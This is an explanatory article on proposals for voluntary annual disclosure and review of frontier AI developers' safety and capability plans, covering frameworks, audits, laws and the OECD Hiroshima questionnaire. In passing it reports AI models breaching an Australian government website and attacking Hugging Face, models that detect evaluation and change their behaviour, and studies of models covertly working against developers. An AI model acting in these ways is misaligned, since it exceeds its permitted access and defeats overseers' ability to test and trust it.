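# Voluntary annual peer review and disclosure of AI developers' safety and capability plans

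## What annual disclosure and peer review would involve

Under the proposed voluntary annual peer review, frontier AI developers would publish their plans for safety work and new capabilities each year and let one another or outsiders examine those plans. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Parts of such a scheme already exist, but people disagree about whether combining them would do much good and whether companies would keep promises that no court enforces.

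The case for the proposal starts with what the public does not learn about an AI developer: which training runs come next, how much of the company's own research its models will take over, and how much money, staff and computing power go into safety. The public sees only the models the company releases and the documents it chooses to publish. In a paper on auditing frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues (2026) wrote that outsiders also lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading companies' safety and security claims are accurate. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but it need not contain a date or a budget.

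Rivalry adds to the difficulty. A developer that holds back a model for three months to finish its security work loses customers to any competitor that does not wait, and the public may be no safer. Each company might accept a shared delay but refuse to delay alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. His plan, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises, proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to the companies, coordination among developers, and coordination among governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, as ETV Bharat reported in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), but it could not do the same for coordination. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

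Disclosure could ease this fear, since a company that can see its rivals spending on safety has less reason to think it is the only one doing so. It could also make things worse, because a developer that learns a competitor plans to finish a stronger model by autumn may rush its own.

### The four steps of a cycle

A full cycle consists of a dated plan, a report in a common format, an examination, and a follow-up the next year. In its plan, for example, a developer might aim to finish a security upgrade by June.

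The plan has to state a specific goal. "Improve security" is so vague that a developer could not fail at it, so nobody would learn anything from the result. A developer might instead commit to ensuring that, by 30 June, nobody can copy the weights of its largest model without the approval of two named employees. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who had them could run the model.) The developer publishes this goal in January, along with the name of the person responsible and the test that will show whether the work is complete.

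Each developer files a report at the end of the year. For the June goal, the company enters whether it finished, when, and what evidence it has. An entry might read "finished in August, except at one data centre". Because every developer uses the same form, a reader can compare that entry with a rival's. If each company wrote an essay in its own format, the same comparison would take days and might be impossible.

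Reviewers from outside the team that did the work then examine the entry. They might read the access logs, interview the security staff and try to copy the weights themselves. They might find that the rule covers employees but not contractors. They write up the finding, publish as much of it as is safe, and recommend that the company close the gap.

The next year's round follows up on the June goal and the recommendation. It records whether the company now covers contractors, still does not, or has dropped the goal and given a reason. This step probably takes the least work and is the easiest to leave out. Without it, a developer can publish attractive new goals every January and never mention the old ones. Scholars of international agreements call this kind of arrangement "pledge and review". Each party sets its own target, reports on it and submits to examination, but faces no penalty for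 missing it.

The June goal comes from a safety plan, a dated statement of the safety research, safeguards and security work that a developer intends to do. A full scheme would also include a capability plan, which states the abilities, training runs or degree of research automation the developer is aiming for. Each plan is hard to judge without the other. For example, a security upgrade due in June may come too late if the model most worth stealing finishes training in March. Companies are also least willing to let competitors read their capability plans.

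### Reports, plans and frameworks

The annual cycle needs both a plan and a later report on what the company did. A report is easier to obtain than a plan, but it is a weaker check, because a company that describes only what it did can present any outcome as the one it intended. A plan sets the standard before anyone knows the result. But if no report later compares the company's actions with the plan, the plan does little more than promote the company.

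Frontier safety frameworks are neither annual disclosure nor peer review. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the published documents, lists what they share: thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, protection of model weights, limits on deployment, and conditions for halting. The rules typically require certain safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. A company whose models stay below the threshold can therefore comply without doing anything, whereas a June disclosure deadline would apply regardless of what its models can do.

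The wording of a plan also matters. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 developers' documents, concluded that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify, and that postponing details limits what anyone can assess before a risk materialises. On that reading, the frameworks help companies with their own thinking more than they help outsiders hold those companies accountable. An annual plan written in the same loose language would have the same problem.

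### Peer review, external review and audit

People use these words loosely, and the differences affect what an examination can find.

Other developers carry out peer review, either directly or by lending staff to a joint body. These reviewers know the work first-hand, and a rival's security engineer is likely to spot a missing control quickly. They are also competitors, so the company under review has reason to show them as little as it can. They usually judge by their own knowledge of good practice rather than a written standard. According to Fladgate, Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release. That would be a similar arrangement, but it would review finished models rather than plans.

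In an external review, an outside organisation reads what the developer wrote and usually gets some access to non-public material. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, copies of models saved partway through training, and conversations with the researchers. Each evaluator will study a different question. Apollo Research will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, while METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Readers should learn more from the results about OpenAI itself than about how it compares with Google.

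An audit ends in a finding on whether the developer meets a stated standard. Deep access does not make up for a missing standard. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator", but Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the text specifies no single testing methodology and sets up no common auditor. Two companies could therefore each pass an examination under the accord by showing quite different things.

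For the June upgrade, a peer reviewer might report that most companies would have covered contractors first. An external reviewer might report that the company's claim is true with one exception. An auditor would report that the company fails a particular clause, because the clause covers everyone with access.

### Why a company might keep an unenforced promise

Reputation is the most obvious reason for a developer to meet the goals it publishes. Customers, investors, regulators and prospective employees may all think less of a developer that misses one. Published scorecards already rely on this concern for reputation. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), produced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute with a panel of outside experts, assessed eight companies and reported critical gaps in risk management and safety planning. The institute published a further *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July.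 But missing a goal harms a developer's reputation only if people can see the failure, and the surest way for a developer to keep a perfect record is to promise very little. Reviewers would therefore have to judge how ambitious a goal was, as well as whether the company met it.

Companies can learn from each other's disclosures without being shamed into it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that developers who share information about risks and remedies can design better safety practices, because one company may revise its thresholds or emergency plans after learning what another has found. Developers seem to have room to improve in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes a "peer ceiling", a measure based on what rival frameworks already contain, which indicates that higher scores are achievable. Seven of the 12 developers scored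 zero on the involvement of internal audit. A rival's audit procedure is easier to copy than its three-month delay, though. Companies can also drop a safeguard after seeing a competitor do so without consequence.

The third reason is fear of a rival's accident, since the public and its government may hold the whole industry responsible. In June 2026, for example, a prototype OpenAI model got into an Australian government health website, and OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). This and other incidents led the government to announce on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these would apply to every frontier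 AI company that wishes to operate in the country, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Developers with no part in any of the incidents would face the same rules, so they have a selfish reason to want to see their competitors' safeguards.

The Australian case is also evidence against relying on such fear, which did not prevent the breach. Companies may make voluntary promises largely because they expect legislation. In July 2023, CNN (2023) reported that developers were uniting around voluntary guardrails ahead of an expected push for binding laws in the United States and the European Union. That motive lasts only as long as companies think that legislation is likely and that good behaviour might soften it.

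### Steps taken so far

Governments and companies have assembled pieces of the cycle since 2023.

- July 2023: President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards, as AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) reported. The resulting White House commitments included outside testing of models and public reports on what they could do.
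- 2023: The G7 group of large economies, under Japan's presidency, issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks.
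- February 2025: The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a questionnaire based on the G7 code. The first round of this Hiroshima reporting framework produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its safety policy around a roadmap of goals and recurring Risk Reports, its published assessments of the risks from its models and of its safeguards.
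- September 2026: Six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning an industry standards body, for launch by early 2027, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported.
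- November 2026: Nine companies and nine national leaders signed a declaration in Paris, whose text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out.

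The accord gained deadlines in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies were to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and a board committee's review of compliance by 31 January 2027. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), quoted the White House as saying that the companies would also announce "a roadmap and timeline" for their technical controls.

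| Arrangement | Dated plan | Report in a common format | Examination | Follow-up the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Public reports, no common format | Of models only | No |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | No | Public reports, no common format | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | One deadline, for publishing a framework | Public reports, no common format | Not required | Only when a company changes its approach |
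| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | No | Yes | OECD analysis of the reports as a group | Companies may update their answers |
| Anthropic's roadmap and Risk Reports, February 2026 | Yes, one developer | Anthropic's own format | Outside review in some cases | Anthropic's own later reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | For internal controls, due December 2026 | No | Yes, no common standard | Board committee within each company |
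| Industry standards body, planned | None reported | For safety incidents | By certified auditors | None reported |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | No | For evaluation findings | "Where appropriate" | No |

No arrangement known in early December 2026 provides all four steps across several developers. Anthropic's comes closest but covers only Anthropic. The accord covers more companies, including Meta, but its roadmap concerns internal controls and leaves out safety spending and the capabilities the companies intend to build. Follow-up is the weakest part of each arrangement, because earlier promises are revisited, if at all, only by the company that made them or by a committee of its board.

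## Three views on whether voluntary review can work

People who agree that the existing arrangements are incomplete draw different conclusions. Some want to build a voluntary scheme now and let legislators borrow from it later. Others think a company's report is worth little until a law requires it and an independent party checks it. Critics of the leading developers object to those companies running a scheme, because it could shut out competitors or make its members look safer than they are.

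The heads of the companies also disagree with one another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared what three of them wanted in July 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from the start, to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would begin with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States. None of them thought companies should be left entirely to themselves, so they disagree mostly about what should come first and who should have final authority.

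### Start voluntarily and legislate later

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argued for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under a federal regulator. A developer whose model reached certain benchmark scores would submit it for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, the government could require every frontier model to pass them before deployment in the United States.

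The reason for this order is that nobody yet knows which tests work. Hassabis expects the body to revise its tests about every three months at first, faster than any legislature could, and to drop those that have become too easy for models. Developers would help write the first tests, since they know the models best. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train models to pass them.

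Hassabis's scheme examines finished models and contains little about plans. The closest it comes to a safety plan is a list of good practices that the body would encourage, including "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research". He does not propose that companies publish the amount of resources, or say who would decide what is sufficient. An annual review of plans would have to address both.

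Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several investors praised the idea. Hassabis told Axios in an interview that he wanted the body to be working before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). However, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That is a large change, because FINRA answers to a federal regulator, and without one the companies would be supervising a body that they also pay for.

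The G7 governments have their own reasons to prefer voluntary reporting. Their laws differ, and a common statute would take years to negotiate, if they could agree on one at all. Their 2023 code of conduct lets each country apply it in its own way, and they called it a living document so that they could revise it. A government that dislikes the answers to the OECD's questionnaire can still legislate, with more information than it had before.

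At the G7 meeting in mid-2026, the heads of AI companies sat beside heads of government and offered to share some oversight duties through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society joined the process and someone could enforce the results. The offer would no longer really be voluntary under those conditions, but the companies' willingness gives governments a starting point.

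Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) offer historical support in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They drew four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, where groups of companies helped to improve safety, and concluded that voluntary initiatives can apply AI firms' expertise and resources to new risks. They addressed five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators, so they evidently did not expect the companies to manage alone. Because they chose industries where cooperation had been important to safety, their cases show that it can work but give little evidence of how often it fails.

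In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy and forecasting, described how voluntary practices can become law. Wildeford wrote that airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations before aviation regulators built formal rules on them. In AI, a single company's policy comes first, then joint promises such as those made at Seoul. If the practices prove workable, most of the industry adopts them, and a legislature can write them into law and add whatever the companies left out. Legislators who skip the trial period may do damage. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews have delayed clean energy projects, sometimes for more than four years.

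He also pointed to a way published plans could gain some force without a new statute. When somebody sues a company for negligence, the court often considers what similar companies normally do. Suppose five of six developers have outsiders test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and the sixth skips the test and releases a model that causes an attack. The injured party could cite the other five as evidence of what reasonable care looks like, and the sixth might have to pay damages even though it never promised to run the test. This would work only after somebody had suffered harm, and only if the practice had become common.

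Wildeford raised good objections to his own argument. Companies can withdraw a promise whenever they like, as Google did with its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, and AI developers may not have that long. An industry can also learn from a disaster only if enough people survive it. Wildeford compared AI with a dam that failed in Pennsylvania in 1911, killing 78 people and leading to the state's first dam safety law.

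This is awkward for Hassabis in particular, since he believes that AI able to match the full range of human thought is probably only a few years away. If he is right, the voluntary stage has to be very short. He says compulsory testing could follow "quickly" once the tests are reliable. But companies that disliked the tests could keep saying they were not reliable yet, and under the current plan no government official could overrule them.

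### What the law already requires

Several governments have made part of the annual cycle compulsory. California was the first American state to do so, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

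The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes those duties. A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and review it at least once a year. Before it deploys a new model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

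SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the state can enforce a voluntary promise once the developer writes it into that framework. A developer worried about enforcement can put less in its framework, or change the framework and publish its reasons.

Other places have followed:

- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.
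- Illinois has enacted SB 315, which Carnegie Endowment researchers count among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.
- The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU code of practice, which dates from July 2025, is an optional way to meet those duties. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

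A developer that declines to sign the EU code still has to comply with the Act, so "voluntary" has a narrower meaning there than in the White House accord.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explained that auditors who assess compliance with state law will have to register from 2029, avoid financial ties that could bias them, and keep their reports for ten years. An auditor may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the developer during the previous 12 months. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but an audit may reduce the developer's liability if its system causes harm.

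That could change, because nine days later Newsom ordered a group of experts to consider whether outsiders should verify the frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 requires (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The group's recommendations would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit how AI is used to design its successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, and they are not yet law.

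For now, SB 53 requires a developer in California to describe how it handles catastrophic risk, but not to say how much it will spend on safety next year, which capabilities it is trying to build, or when it will finish a particular safeguard. The developer also does not have to hire an auditor to check its plans or let a rival read them. A voluntary annual review would add these disclosures and checks.

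### Require the report and check it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Newsom's request, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It cited cigarette companies, which had misled the public about existing evidence, and concluded that transparency alone was not enough and that companies' claims needed independent validation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, quoted that passage in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and complained that SB 53 had left out much of the verification. Without a strong requirement for outside checks, ARI wrote, the state might catch only fairly egregious violations.

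Senator Scott Wiener deliberately left third-party audits out of SB 53. His earlier California bill, SB 1047, had included them, but Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's prediction that audits could return under the state's next governor.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, see more value in SB 53 as it stands. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) developed the point in *Trust but Verify*, describing a dilemma for legislators: if they act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53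 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, so that legislators can use that evidence when they write the next law.

That reasoning is close to Hassabis's, since both would let practice come before detailed rules. But under SB 53 a company cannot stop reporting when the results become embarrassing, and officials have some power to check its claims. Even so, the Carnegie report calls the law a first step and says that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Whether readers can check anything in a framework will depend on how much detail it must contain, which is still partly an open question.

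*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of what checking would involve. It argues that publication is not enough, because some facts that bear on safety, such as the exact defences around a model's weights, ought to stay secret, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. In other industries, an auditor reads the secret material and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI, with auditors given access to a model's internal workings, training processes, staff, and records of how the company divides its computing power. How a company divides its computing power is part of its safety investment, so an auditor could in principle confirm a spending claim without revealing the accounts.

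They define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor relies on the company's word. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public material and assesses risk across the whole company. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Audits today can therefore catch carelessness or excessive optimism but may miss skilled deception.

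A developer can alter a model or the software around it within days, which may make last month's finding false. Brundage and colleagues would therefore state explicit conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions are no longer met. They would reserve deep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and review a model again after a major release or an incident. On this account, a yearly review is much better suited to assessing a company's staffing, budget and decision-making than the behaviour of its latest model.

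Besides a legal mandate, they suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that insurers could be clearer about which risks they will cover. Some of the authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more evaluation. They also know better than most people how little access evaluators usually get.

ARI would go furthest in replacing voluntary arrangements. Its August 2026 plan for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its own framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised to test each model for one hour and did so would pass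 the first check but could fail the second, because an hour may be far too short. Voluntary schemes tend to check only whether a developer follows its framework, since nobody has the authority to decide whether the framework is good enough.

The same plan would require developers to report every three months on how far they have automated their own research. They would state what share of their computing power goes to autonomous work and what share of the results a person examines. They would also have four business days to tell the government about any important change between reports. Most of this would stay confidential, and the public would see summaries only of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI's arrangement avoids the most awkward feature of peer review because officials, rather than competitors, would read the sensitive figures. It also covers what a company has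 already automated rather than what it plans to automate next.

Supporters of a voluntary start can answer that independent checkers hardly exist yet. ARI concedes that there is no healthy market for them and would have government staff do all the examinations at first. Existing evaluators also depend on the companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry cannot "grade its own homework". Yet Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that she has acknowledged that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest.

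Evaluators can depend heavily on the companies they investigate. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided that access for free, and the model METR used belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The case shows that a serious investigation can need resources that an independent body may struggle to pay for, though it does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI. ARI proposes passing developers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs and capping how much of an evaluator's income can come from one company.

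Money would not remove every difficulty. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, pointed out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Even an auditor with full access to the weights and training records may therefore not know how a model will act outside the test. Audits required by law would face this problem as much as voluntary schemes do. It is a reason to examine a company's staffing, security and decisions as well as its models, which is roughly what a review of plans would do.

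### Keep the leading companies from running it

Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss slowing down. The sharpest attack on industry cooperation has come from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that would police it. He replied on 15 September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions from competition law while they lobby for new regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson added that such companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", in remarks that The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also carried. The Trump administration has called the bid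 "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Smaller developers make a similar charge. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a Canadian company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download. He wrote that rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* quoted an earlier post in which his co-founder Nick Frosst warned of "tech oligarchy control". Frosst was arguing for open models in general, not discussing the standards body.

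A scheme could unintentionally favour its founders. Assigning 50 people to prepare reports and host reviewers is feasible for a company with thousands of employees but not for one with 200. If customers or insurers begin to expect membership, the smaller company has to pay for the extra staff or lose business. Reviewers on loan from a large competitor might also learn what the smaller company plans to build.

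Open-weight developers also worry that review could lead to rules they cannot meet. Hassabis wants companies to work with his standards body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can quickly fix or withdraw it, but one that has published the weights cannot get the copies back. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a model would therefore forbid open release in practice, even though it applied to everyone. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but critics could reasonably object if only companies with closed models write it.

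Civil-society critics worry more about credibility than competition. Miranda Bogen directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy organisation. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were measurement standards, ways to tell affected people about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibility. Without them, she said, evaluations could end up as "a checkbox exercise". A company could then advertise that it had passed a review without fixing the fault the reviewers had found.

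Rost raises a related objection about who takes part. He compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and judged the voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. One of his tests is whether the people affected can challenge a decision and have somebody override it. If developers review one another, people outside the industry may be able to read the result but have no standing to dispute it. Rost made the ratings alone and presents his conclusions as hypotheses, so they are more useful as a list of things to check than as proof of failure.

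Both complaints could be true of the same scheme. They seem to conflict because a review demanding enough to keep companies out might also make models safer. But a scheme might require a lot of expensive paperwork, which large companies can afford, without checking whether safeguards work. The remedy is to judge the scheme by the faults it finds and gets fixed, rather than by the number of pages its members file.

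The critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, and Ferguson serves a president who has rejected calls for new AI regulation. A day after OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC was also investigating the two companies over possible harm to consumers. None of this makes the critics' argument wrong, and people who stand to lose from a scheme are often the first to notice how it might exclude them.

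Hassabis had anticipated some of these objections. He would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most startups and universities. Any organisation whose model met the criteria could join. But he expected membership to carry "significant prestige", and critics fear the companies will get that prestige before they have earned it. The companies also don't all oppose open models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter in favour of open-source AI that Cohere supported, BetaKit reported, but Anthropic did not.

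Industry supporters can also reply that a review of safety plans needs much less cooperation than a joint slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows some coordination against catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express. If they are right, Ferguson's strongest objection applies to Amodei's request but only partly to an annual review, and even less to one limited to safety plans.

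Those who favour legal requirements would answer the critics differently, by taking the decisions away from the companies. Under ARI's plan, developers would contribute knowledge, but a regulator would set the standards and impose every penalty. This should answer Gomez's objection about who writes the rules better than it answers Ferguson's, since Ferguson regards regulation itself as a possible barrier to entry. ARI tries to limit that danger by covering only a handful of well-funded companies and by having the whole law expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

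### The factual questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power the state should have over private research, but much of it depends on checkable facts.

- Do companies answer the same questions in comparable ways? The case for a common questionnaire assumes that they do. If they do not, somebody will have to set a standard for the answers as well as the questions.
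- Can developers disclose their plans without helping competitors or thieves? If they can publish useful targets and spending figures, a public scheme is possible. If most of the useful material has to stay secret, the choice is between an auditor under a duty of confidence and a confidential report to the government.
- Do reviewers find faults, and do companies then fix them? A record of specific findings and repairs would answer much of Bogen's criticism. Years of favourable reports with no corrections would support it.
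- Can rivals cooperate on this lawfully? Lehane and Amodei disagree about whether companies need a waiver, and the answer may differ for safety plans, capability plans and an agreement to delay a model.
- Do companies keep their commitments when it becomes expensive? The path from voluntary practice to law depends on practices that last long enough for legislators to copy. Google's reversal on weapons is one case at one company, and a fair judgement needs a record across the industry.
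- Does pressure from peers work without a regulator behind it? Aviation and nuclear power are the most encouraging examples, but both industries had government regulators with the power to shut companies down, and the companies may have listened to one another partly for that reason.

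## What the existing reporting formats ask and what companies answer

Several leading AI developers answered a common safety questionnaire in 2025 and again in 2026. The questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7, and it is the best test so far of whether a common form produces answers that readers can compare. Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks and reports on individual models. These contain more technical detail, but each company largely decides what to include.

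### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD built the questionnaire around the 11 actions in the G7 code of conduct. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

- Risk identification: how the organisation classifies risks, and how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development.
- Risk management and security: how it protects model weights, and whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff.
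- Transparency: what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limitations.
- Governance and incidents: whether it trains staff on its policies, and whether it tells others when something goes wrong.
- Content authentication: how it lets people know that they are dealing with an AI system or with material that one produced.
- Research and investment: how it "advances" research and investment in safety, security, fairness and similar aims.
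- Human and global interests: what it does for digital literacy, the environment and the UN's development goals.

All but one of the questions have free-text answers. The exception is a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks.

Nearly all the questions on the form concern current practice. A company describes how it protects its model weights now, but not what it plans to improve by a given date. The section on research and investment has no questions about how much the company spends or how many people it employs on safety. Only a few questions concern anything countable, such as how often the company reviews its security measures, and companies can answer these vaguely, with words like "regularly".

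According to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) form takes about three to four hours to complete. That is enough time to summarise existing policies but far too little to find out whether staff follow them.

Any organisation that develops, deploys or provides advanced AI can file a report at any time, and the OECD invites it to update the report every year. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name, without first reviewing, screening, verifying or redacting them. It warns that a listing is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or a certification of compliance with the code. The organisation ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

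The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explained that the G7 had asked the OECD to find ways to "monitor" how organisations apply the code. In practice the OECD monitors by collecting companies' own accounts. If a developer claimed to have an insider-threat programme that did not exist, the OECD would publish the claim. An advantage of publishing answers in full is that an employee or a journalist might then expose the false claim, but this depends on someone outside the OECD checking it.

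Filers must also leave out confidential and proprietary information. A developer can write that it restricts access to its weights, but it would probably have to omit the details a security engineer would need to judge the restrictions. A public form can therefore cover only part of what a reviewer would want to know.

### Who has filed

The OECD tested a draft of its reporting framework with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024. It opened the finished framework in February 2025 and published the first 19 reports in April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists these reports, which came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several Japanese technology companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. The total reached 20 in May and 25 by the end of the year, including one that Amazon filed in October.

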